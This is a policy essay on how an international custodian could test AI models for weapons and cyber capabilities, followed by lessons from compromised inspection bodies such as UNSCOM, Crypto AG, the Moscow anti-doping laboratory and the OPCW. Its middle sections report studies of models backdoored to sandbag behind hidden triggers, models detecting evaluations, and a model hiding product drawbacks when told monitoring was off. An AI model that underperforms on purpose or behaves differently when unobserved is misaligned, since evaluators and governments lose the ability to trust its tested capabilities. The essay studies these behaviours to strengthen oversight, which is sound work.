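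Much of this work could take place inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues list reading a model's internal activity and steering it among the tests that normally require the weights. An enclave holds the weights and the tester's code on the same protected machine, so the code could do both without giving anyone a copy of the model. In the Gemini pilot, testers worked only with prompts and answers.

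Retraining the model inside the enclave is also possible in principle, although retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model. Training a small add-on takes much less memory. The custodian would erase the retrained copy afterwards, because a model trained to give better answers about weapons is more dangerous than the one the state submitted.

Because both sides must approve the code before a double-blind run, a developer with something to hide could reject the tools that would expose it. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on a list of permitted elicitation tools before either knew which models it would submit.

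Skilled testers also read transcripts and adjust their prompts, which they can't do if only a score leaves the machine. The custodian could let its staff practise on harmless proxies, whose transcripts are safe to read, and then freeze the set-up before running the secret items. AISI already keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks, because tuning prompts on the test itself inflates the score. However, the staff could not correct a set-up that worked well on the proxies and badly on the real items.

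### When the model is built to fail

In 2025, AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest to see whether testers could catch sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless a hidden trigger was present. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

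One sandbagger, Cedar, was a model with 70 billion parameters that imitated the answers of one with 8 billion. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 without its password and 11, the correct answer, with it. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indents. With two-space indents, it worked normally.

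The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, a dishonest one, was fit for release. The probes had flagged Cedar, but the testers did not trust them enough, partly because the probes also reacted to one honest model's habit of using double negatives.

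The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It trained copies on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. This exposed Cedar, and the score rose to two out of five. The testers ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later trial raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Some honest models also improved, in one case by ten points on difficult science questions, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

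A custodian has an easier job than those testers because it only needs to know what the model can do, not whether anyone cheated. It could retrain every model on a worked example and record the score before and after. The higher score would include some improvement that a thief with the weights could obtain but ordinary users of a closed model could not.

The custodian would need to give the model, inside the enclave, at least one real solution for each kind of hazardous task. Training Oak on other subjects did not raise its hacking score, and a state could similarly hide one narrow skill. Teaching the models not to refuse did not help either, and performance on most tasks got worse.

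The experiment had only two sandbaggers in its final round, both built from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a simple password may be easier to unlock than others. A government could also assign far more than 3 or 4 people to hiding an ability. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits and judged the top two infeasible in January 2026. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company they are examining only at the highest level.

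### Models that recognise a test

A model might also underperform without anyone having trained it to. To do so deliberately, it would first have to notice that it was being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

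These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they act on it. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended, because the model so often said it was being tested.

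A custodian will have trouble disguising a test from the model. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* points out that stripping identifying details from a machine may not help, because an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. A pathogen question with a strict answer format is also a clue.

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tried changing what the model believes about the test. They placed 13 open-weight models in tempting situations, and none reliably saved its good behavior for when it suspected that someone was watching. They therefore instructed two models to pursue a hidden goal only when unobserved, and used a third that others had trained to seek rewards. They then trained the models on invented documents supporting the claim that monitoring was off.

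In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant whose customer asked about drawbacks. When a memo reported that monitoring was down, it hid the drawbacks in 11% of conversations before the training and 90% after. When it disclosed them before the training, it usually mentioned oversight or a possible trap. Across the experiments, the gap between behaviour with and without apparent monitoring widened by 24 to 68 points.

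A custodian could use the same technique to persuade a copy of the model that a high score would have no consequences. But the training often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add a step to limit the harm. This damage is a bigger problem in a capability test, because it lowers the score and looks just like sandbagging. Haroen and colleagues also caution that finding no change does not show that a model is hiding nothing.

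Today's methods may miss a well-hidden ability, so the custodian should reserve the right to test again. The fingerprint makes this possible without the custodian keeping a copy of the weights. The developer would keep the file and, several years later, load it into an enclave, which would confirm that it was the same one. Better elicitation might then reveal an ability that the first test missed. A state could claim to have lost the file, but a rival that already suspected it of cheating might not believe the claim.

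## Scoring the test and reporting the result

When a run ends, the secure enclave holds the model's answers to perhaps 200 secret questions. The custodian has to turn those answers into a finding that two governments can use, without showing either government the questions or giving it detailed information about the other's model.

### What leaves the enclave

Counting bits is one way to compare the possible reports. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a report that could take any of *N* values carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

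| What the custodian releases | Possible values on a 200-item test | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below a threshold (pass or fail) | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four bands | 4 | 2 bits |
| Total score | 201 | About 7.65 bits |
| A right-or-wrong mark for every item | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |
| Full transcripts, at 1,000 tokens an answer | Practically unlimited | Several million bits |

These figures are upper limits. If both governments were already 99% sure of the verdict, a pass or fail would give them only 0.08 bits of information on average. The harm also depends on who reads the marks. Two hundred marks mean little to someone who has never seen the questions, but a government that wrote a sealed set of questions could match the marks to them and see which steps of a task the rival's model fails.

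A government could work out the result on every question from a total score if it also decided how many marks each question was worth. If ten questions were worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 marks, every combination of right answers would add up to a different total between 0 and 1,023. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) applied this idea to machine-learning competitions and showed that, under many common scoring formulas, a single precisely reported score can reveal every hidden answer. The custodian should therefore give every question equal marks and report only rounded results.

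The enclave can output a pass or fail without anyone seeing the score. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which is richer. Each sends a bank balance to the enclave, which outputs the name of the richer one and deletes everything. In a weapons test, the custodian would upload the answers and a government could upload the threshold. This would let the US government use its classified cyber threshold without disclosing it. Britain and Norway tried out information barriers for warhead inspections that similarly reduced a detailed measurement to a pass or fail.

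The drawback of a one-bit result is that it hides how close the score was to the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trials with experts measured an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. A government that heard only "below" both times would have had no warning that the second model was almost at the threshold.

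Four bands (well below, just below, just above and well above) would give that warning but reveal one more bit of information. Each band should be at least ten percentage points wide, since chance alone moves a 200-item score by a few points. Both governments could receive the band at the same moment, while the custodian kept the total score sealed in case of an appeal.

### Why the threshold must not move

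Suppose a government could ask for a new threshold after each verdict, and the model got 137 of 200 questions right. The government asks whether it got at least 100, then 150, 125, 137, 143, 140 and 138. Each answer roughly halves the remaining possibilities, and after seven the government knows the exact score. Finding any score out of 200 takes at most eight runs. If every run used new questions, the government would get only an estimate within a few points, but that would be nearly as useful as the exact score.

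A submitting state could exploit repeated runs even if the threshold stayed fixed. A model whose true score is five points above the threshold has about an 8% chance of scoring below it on a random sample of 200 questions. If the state could submit the model five times and keep the lowest score, the chance of getting a score below the threshold would be about one in three.

Machine-learning competitions have for years leaked information about their hidden answers through the scores they release. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes how Whitehill worked out the hidden answers in a cancer-screening contest from the scores the organisers returned. He achieved a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 without training a model for the task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the organisers of another contest reused the same 100 hidden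 puzzles from 2020 to 2024 and released an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed very little, but contestants could learn from the changes in their scores.

*The Ladder* (2015) proposed announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. In a simulated attack where a contestant submitted random guesses and combined the lucky ones, the announced score stayed close to the true score. A custodian that does only a few runs a year can use a simpler rule. The governments would write the threshold, the number of questions and the number of runs per model into their agreement before anyone submits a model, and every run would count.

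### Who grades the answers

A program can mark multiple-choice questions and check many longer tasks by testing what the model produced. Liu and colleagues recommend such checks over human or model graders because anyone can repeat them. Open answers, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed, need a grader's judgement.

A second AI model could grade the tested model's answers inside the enclave, so that nobody would have to read them. Consistent grading is easier to get this way than accurate grading. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring 2,160 attempts at tasks by AI agents. When a model grader judged the same attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of attempts.

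The choice of grader is also political. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model graders overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. Some also significantly overrated models from their own provider. Giving graders a reference answer and a grading guide should reduce these errors, and the custodian could use one American and one Chinese open-weight grader.

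Adding graders helps less than their number suggests because their errors are correlated. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 language questions on which 100 people had already voted. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten graders, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

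People need to read every answer on which the two graders disagree and a random tenth of the rest. In a joint test by several governments' institutes, human reviewers found errors in automated grading that had looked comparable across languages (Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that a custodian could copy. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI, and an adjudicator joined when two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

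An answer usually reveals its question, so no American should grade the hazardous answers of an American model. Washington would not allow a Chinese grader, who would learn how the model reasons. Specialists from third countries would therefore grade these answers in the custodian's secure room, with the model's name removed. Graders from each government could mark the same transcript only for harmless proxy items that the custodian was about to retire. Neutral staff can't lawfully read secret nuclear answers, so those items would need exact answers that a program can mark.

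### Control models

A laboratory could report a low score because the model is weak, because its staff are bad at elicitation or because someone wanted a low score. Blind controls help distinguish these causes. The custodian would give each laboratory three models under code letters: the submitted one, one that both governments know falls below the threshold and one that both know exceeds it. OPCW laboratories receive authentic samples the same way, with a control and a blank in unmarked containers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Lab's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*.

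The custodian would discard the run if the weak control scored above the threshold, because the grading would be too generous or the questions too easy. It would also discard the run if the strong control scored below the threshold. The laboratory would have failed to bring out an ability that the control has, so a low score for the submitted model would be uninformative. Open-weight models could serve as the controls.

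The controls should have true scores fairly close to the threshold, or they will catch only large mistakes. With a threshold of 50%, controls at 35% and 65% would almost never land on the wrong side by chance in a 200-item test. Controls at 43% and 57% would catch smaller mistakes, but about one honest run in 22 would fail by chance.

A dishonest laboratory that wanted to lower the submitted model's score would first have to identify it. It could rule out the weak control from its answers, but it would have an even chance of sabotaging the strong control by mistake and exposing itself. Three strong controls would cut its chance of guessing correctly to one in four. These odds assume that nobody recognises the models by their style, which the laboratory's engineers might be able to do.

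A control also has to resemble the thing it checks. One study in *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately leaked test questions to a model to test whether an audit would detect the leak. The first leak had no effect because it did not match what the scoring program read. Another raised the score by 49 points, but the audit missed it because the audit's rewritten questions kept the same answer options. Likewise, a model trained on made-up facts would be a poor choice of strong control for a hacking test.

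### How many laboratories must agree

Suppose the custodian uses three laboratories, each of which raises a false alarm on 5% of the models below the threshold and detects 90% of those above it. Estimating these rates would require many control runs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a test of an auditing tool that raised no false alarms in 60 clean cases, but that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5%.

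If the laboratories' errors are independent, their probabilities multiply. Two specific laboratories both raise a false alarm 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both detect a dangerous model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If any two of the three laboratories are enough, the detection rate is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or about 97%, and the same formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. The last two columns of the table assume instead that half of each laboratory's errors come from a cause that affects all three.

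| Rule for declaring a model above the threshold | False alarms, independent errors | Detection, independent errors | False alarms, half of errors shared | Detection, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Two named laboratories agree | 0.25% | 81% | 2.6% | 85% |
| Any two of three agree | 0.7% | 97% | 2.7% | 94% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 99.9% | 10% | 95% |

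The two-of-three rule is the best of these rules for a formal verdict. If one in 20 submitted models were above the threshold, about half of a single laboratory's alarms would be false, compared with about one in eight under the two-of-three rule, provided that the laboratories' errors were independent.

The three laboratories' errors would not be independent. All three would probably use the same test items, so a wrong reference answer, a leaked question or a model that hides its ability well would mislead all of them. Correcting the answer key would remove only some of the shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme questions. Mistakes in the answer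 key were not the main cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that nobody has measured the share of common-cause failures in AI audits, so the figure of one half in the table is only an illustration.

Majority voting can also let two low scores outvote a high one that came from better elicitation. It is better to give the high-scoring laboratory's prompts and tools to one of the others and have it repeat the test. If it also gets a high score, the original scores differed because the laboratories used different methods. The institutes that ran joint tests found that even minor differences in set-up could have a large effect on results (Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*).

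### What a result above the threshold means

A result above the threshold means that a model, with the custodian's prompts and tools, answered more than an agreed share of the questions correctly. It does not show whether the model would help someone build a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Luca Righetti's view that a model that cannot do a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. A low score is evidence of safety only if the model performed as well as it could on the test.

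*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The effect was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance.

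That result is already becoming outdated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, 60 people with AI access requested materials, but only 29 of them used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A threshold the governments based on 2025 trials could therefore understate the danger of a newer model.

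The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Gupta and colleagues tested one unreleased model with 527 teams of non-experts, who planned attacks on paper. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of plans in biology and up to 69% in chemistry, exceeding the study's 10% threshold in all four fields. But only radiological weapons met the test for material uplift, a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale for both new and revised plans. A custodian would have reported four alarms based on instruction quality but only one based on uplift.

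Developers also deliberately set some thresholds below the point of danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes setting a safety buffer because companies can't test constantly. Crossing such a threshold means the model is getting close to the point of danger.

A high score does not prove a breach of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing and acquiring weapons, and a model that understands viruses may have been built to help design vaccines. A high score would break a rule only if two governments had agreed not to release models above the threshold. Even then, the custodian should report the measurement and leave the governments to judge compliance.

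The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what a test is for, so that readers know how far to apply the result. According to UK AISI's summary, the institute also recommends that evaluators explain their methods but withhold weapons and cyber datasets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Without describing any test items, a custodian could disclose the model's fingerprint, the date, the field, the band, the level of access, the number of laboratories that agreed and whether the controls gave the expected results.

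### Appeals and second tests

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving audited companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For a custodian, that would mean accepting appeals on a short list of grounds, such as a wrong fingerprint, a failed control, a software fault or a departure from the agreed procedure. If a state objected to the questions, which it could not read, a panel of specialists from third countries would check the disputed items and report only whether they were sound.

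A successful appeal should lead to one new run with fresh questions. If the first run was invalid, the custodian should throw out its score. If the first run was valid but its score was close to the threshold, the custodian should pool the two scores. If only the second score counted, a model whose true score is five points above the threshold would have an 8% chance of scoring below it. Pooling all 400 answers cuts that to about 2%. The rival government should have the same right to challenge a low result, with the same limit of one new run.

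A state might instead change its model and ask for another test. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon's model no longer exceeded the thresholds after the company added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem. The changed model would have a new fingerprint, so the custodian should treat it as a new submission and leave the old result on record. The custodian should also say whether the change removed the ability or only made the model refuse, because anyone who stole the weights could probably make the model stop refusing.

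### When the custodian has to give a warning

Some findings need to be reported before the final report is ready. For example, the model might produce a working attack on software that millions of people use, or give unexpectedly good help with a dangerous pathogen shortly before the model's release.

If only a score band leaves the enclave in a fully double-blind test, nobody reads the model's answers, so even the custodian might not know that one of them was alarming. The agreed software could also release a few warning flags, for example when the model's attack code works on an up-to-date system or the model tries to leave its test environment. Each flag would add at most one bit to the report, and both governments would have to approve it in advance.

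The model's owner should get the results first, because only the owner can delay a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With outside filters off, an early version had refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading the checks on DNA orders. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions, one of which refused every request in that test with the filters off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The model still had the underlying ability, since a version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test.

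SecureBio could tell OpenAI exactly what had gone wrong, but a custodian's warning would have to be vaguer, perhaps giving only the field, the severity and whether the model was already public. The rival government should get the same warning after a short fixed delay, such as a week, or immediately if the model was public. Telling it nothing would look like collusion when the news came out. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September would be the obvious way to send the warning.

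Software flaws are harder to handle because the people at risk may live in neither country. The custodian should tell the software's maintainers enough to fix the flaw, although either government might prefer to keep it secret so its own spies can use it. A state might also have built a sealed test item around a flaw it was already exploiting. The agreement would have to forbid such items and give the custodian a clear right to contact maintainers, because neither government would grant that right after a valuable flaw was found.

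GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response. Two governments could do the same for the bands. "Just above" could mean a second test within 30 days, and "well above" could mean an immediate call between officials and a pause before release. The custodian could not enforce the pause. If the owner released the model anyway, the custodian could publish a one-sentence warning, provided its founding agreement let it do so without either government's permission.

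## How a custodian can be captured, spied on or discredited

Governments will act on a custodian's findings only if they believe it is independent, and the history of similar bodies gives them reason to doubt that. Intelligence services have used weapons inspections and Switzerland's reputation for neutrality as cover. A major funder has forced out the head of an agency, and governments have attacked findings they disliked. An AI custodian would face these dangers and a few that a chemical laboratory does not.

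### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts, often for a few weeks at a time. Because Iraqi security units kept moving documents and materials out of reach, the inspectors began eavesdropping on them. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's Mossad to provide scanners, which inspectors carried around the country in backpacks. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the recordings from 1996 and 1997 were carried by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States.

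UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, but they apparently did not know that the American technicians who installed and ran some of UNSCOM's equipment had hidden antennas in it. The antennas picked up microwave messages, unrelated to banned weapons, between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

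The press exposed both operations. The Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first reports on 6 January 1999, using sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, and the Post reported the antennas on 2 March. American officials carefully described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). After the second story, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). The Arms Control Association thought the revelations might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. A year after they left, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission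 that put its inspectors on the UN payroll.

UNSCOM needed technicians from a country other than the supplier's to open, install and maintain its equipment. They could have found a hidden antenna, which paying staff UN salaries would not have exposed. A custodian could insist on such technicians and refuse gifts of equipment from any submitting state, though it would pay more, wait longer for repairs and probably void some warranties.

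The scanners are a harder case because UNSCOM had a good reason to use them. A custodian cannot find undeclared models by itself, so it would be tempted to accept help from a government that says it knows where one is. UNSCOM's mistake was to let so much information flow back to the countries that helped it. A custodian could accept tips on condition that it never told the source anything in return, even whether the tip was correct. Intelligence services would probably offer fewer tips on those terms.

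### Crypto AG and Swiss neutrality

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world. The fullest official account of its ownership is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. American intelligence first used the company with its Swedish owner's consent, then bought it jointly with West German intelligence in 1970. German intelligence withdrew at the end of 1993. Some of the exported machines were "weak", meaning that the owners could break their encryption with a realistic amount of effort.

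The operation stayed secret for about 50 years, until journalists published parts of a leaked American history of it in February 2020. A Swiss intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the company. The Swiss service obtained technical details and customer lists so that it could read the weak machines' messages too, and later did so with American consent. It did not tell the defence minister. According to Swissinfo, the ministers in office in 2020 had learned of the affair only in autumn 2019.

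Customers could have protected themselves by examining the machines. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test what they bought and influence the design. Foreign buyers evidently could not check as thoroughly or did not try.

The affair also weakens Switzerland's case for hosting a custodian. The committee found that Swiss law still allows a foreign intelligence service to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if it works with the Swiss service. The committee wanted a political assessment before any such operation but did not call for a ban. Switzerland could promise in a headquarters agreement never to use the custodian this way, but Beijing could not check that it kept the promise.

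### The Moscow laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits laboratories to test athletes' urine. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) found that the accredited laboratory in Moscow had hidden positive results on the orders of the Russian sports ministry. From 2011 onwards, staff sent every positive result from a first test, with the athlete's name, to Yuri Nagornykh, the deputy minister, who answered "SAVE" or "QUARANTINE". After a "SAVE", the laboratory reported a negative result to WADA and falsified its records to match.

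This was difficult in front of foreign observers, so at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi the Russians swapped the urine instead. At night, staff passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the laboratory's secure area. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the supposedly tamper-proof bottles away and brought them back open. Staff refilled them with clean urine that the athletes had given earlier, adding salt or water to match the density recorded in the paperwork.

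The cover-up began to fail in December 2014, when a German television documentary led WADA to announce that it would collect the Moscow laboratory's stored samples. The laboratory destroyed about 8,000 of its roughly 10,000 samples. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, listed 37 athletes whose remaining samples could cause trouble, and the FSB opened bottles again. A commission reported on the laboratory in November 2015. WADA suspended the laboratory the next day, and it lost its accreditation in April 2016. Rodchenkov described the Sochi operation to the New York Times that May. McLaren also relied on forensic evidence. Microscopes showed scratches inside the bottle caps, six samples held more salt than a healthy person's urine should contain, and DNA in three of the December samples did not belong to the named athletes.

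Blind controls, which work well against careless laboratories, would probably not have exposed the scheme. The Moscow staff measured each sample correctly and then looked up whose it was. They could report a planted control honestly because it belonged to nobody the ministry wanted to protect. To stop selective cheating, the organisers must either hide from the laboratory whose sample it is testing, which is hard with AI models, or keep a second sample where the laboratory cannot reach it. WADA's decision to ship the bottles abroad did the most damage to the scheme. An AI custodian could have a laboratory in another country repeat the test on the same fingerprinted weights, as long as the submitting state could not choose the laboratory.

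### Forcing out a director

José Bustani of Brazil became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and American officials later accused him of managing money poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have weakened the case for war.

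*Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, a court for staff disputes, records the votes on Bustani's removal. In March, an American no-confidence motion failed in the Executive Council with 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then requested a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7. The 43 abstentions, from nearly half of the governments present, did not protect him.

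Bustani claimed that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. In July 2003 the tribunal set his dismissal aside on other grounds, without ruling on that claim. It called the stated reasons extremely vague and found that he had had no procedural guarantee. Dismissing a director at will, the judges wrote, would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They awarded him €50,000 for moral injury, €5,000 in costs and most of the salary he would have earned until 2005. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already held it for a year.

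The tribunal accepted that a director could be dismissed for grave misconduct after a hearing before an independent body. A custodian's founding agreement should require such a hearing before any dismissal. It could also give the director a single long term, so that nobody can threaten to block a renewal, but the founders might then have to keep a poor director for years.

### Money as a lever

Every member of the OPCW knows how much the United States pays, so the United States can pressure the organization without a formal threat. The clearest case of a funder stopping payment came in October 2011, when UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine as a member. The United States, which paid about 22% of UNESCO's budget, cut off its contributions, as American law required.

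A custodian with two equal funders would be more exposed to financial pressure than UNESCO. Paying for five years in advance would help at first, but in the fourth year both governments could start to bargain over the next payment while the custodian was reporting on their latest models. A reserve that the funders kept topped up would avoid that deadline. If the custodian cost €35 million a year and one government stopped paying its half, a reserve of €52.5 million would cover the gap for three years. An endowment would remove this leverage completely. At a real return of 3% a year, it would need to be about €1.2 billion, which is little compared with what AI companies spend on data centres but a lot for governments to give to a body that might embarrass them.

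Bringing in more funders is cheaper. If ten countries paid equal shares, losing one would cost the custodian only 10% of its income. But each would expect something in return, probably including access to the findings. AI companies must not pay the whole bill, even though they could easily afford it.

### The car outside the OPCW

On 13 April 2018, the day after the OPCW published its Salisbury findings, Dutch military intelligence stopped a Russian operation against the organisation in The Hague. Dutch civilian intelligence and British services helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Dutch government disclosed the operation on 4 October, and American prosecutors announced charges against seven Russian military intelligence officers.

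The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that four officers arrived on diplomatic passports and parked a rental car next to the OPCW, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi. It says they intended to go on to Spiez, the Swiss laboratory that Lavrov named the next day. It also says the equipment held traces of earlier operations, including one at a Swiss hotel during a 2016 anti-doping conference, where the hackers had broken into a Canadian official's laptop. No court has tested these claims, and a Russian spokeswoman called the Dutch accusations "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018).

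The hackers could not reach the custodian's isolated computers from a car in the street, so they would probably target its people instead. In the anti-doping cases, they followed officials to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne and attacked them through hotel Wi-Fi. A custodian's part-time reviewers would also have to travel, and an intelligence service that obtained their names and flights would know whom to approach. Reviewers could travel without work devices, which would be unpopular but cost little.

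According to the indictment, the same group published stolen medical records of about 250 athletes and contacted some 186 reporters to draw attention to them. The group had first altered some of the WADA documents. If the custodian hashed its confidential reports as well as its test items, it could later prove to the agreed arbiter that a "leaked" version was false.

The OPCW relied on its host country to stop the hackers, and OPCW (2018) pointed out that the Netherlands is responsible for protecting its headquarters. A custodian would also need a host with a good counter-intelligence service, but the Swiss affair shows that such a service may use the body it guards for its own purposes. Because British intelligence helped the Dutch, China might also fear that a host with Western partners would look away if the hackers were American.

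### The dissent over Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town near Damascus. The final report of an OPCW fact-finding team, on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. In May an activist group in Britain published an internal engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. He thought the two gas cylinders at the scene were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

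The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, was the main author of the team's first draft. Whelan (2026) objects that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He also says that the levels of some chlorinated chemicals at the scene were no higher than in the natural environment, and that including this evidence would have reversed the report's conclusions. He says his letter to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, challenged the conduct of the investigation, not whether an attack had taken place.

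In response, the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) stated that Henderson was not a member of the fact-finding team. It said that neither he nor Whelan took part in the last seven months of the team's investigation, when the team did most of its analysis and consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. It also said that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report. Investigators interviewed 29 people and concluded that both men had broken confidentiality rules, but found too little evidence to say who had leaked the assessment to the website.

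The OPCW's conclusion about Douma looks sound. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*, the investigative site Bellingcat and other outside experts read the leaked papers and decided that they did not undermine that conclusion. In 2023 a separate OPCW team, charged with identifying culprits, blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter. Critics have not produced a comparable account of how rebels could have staged the scene.

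The OPCW nevertheless handled the dissent badly. Whelan quotes an internal email, revealed in his legal case, passing on the Director-General's instruction "to not engage with this person". In late 2025, the tribunal that had ruled for Bustani found that the OPCW had disciplined Whelan without due process, and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) points out that the judges did not consider what happened in Douma, but that people who call the attack a fake hailed the ruling as vindication. The article, which is hostile to the dissenters, also argues that the OPCW's secrecy left it exposed, because it expected the public to trust its experts without seeing their reasoning.

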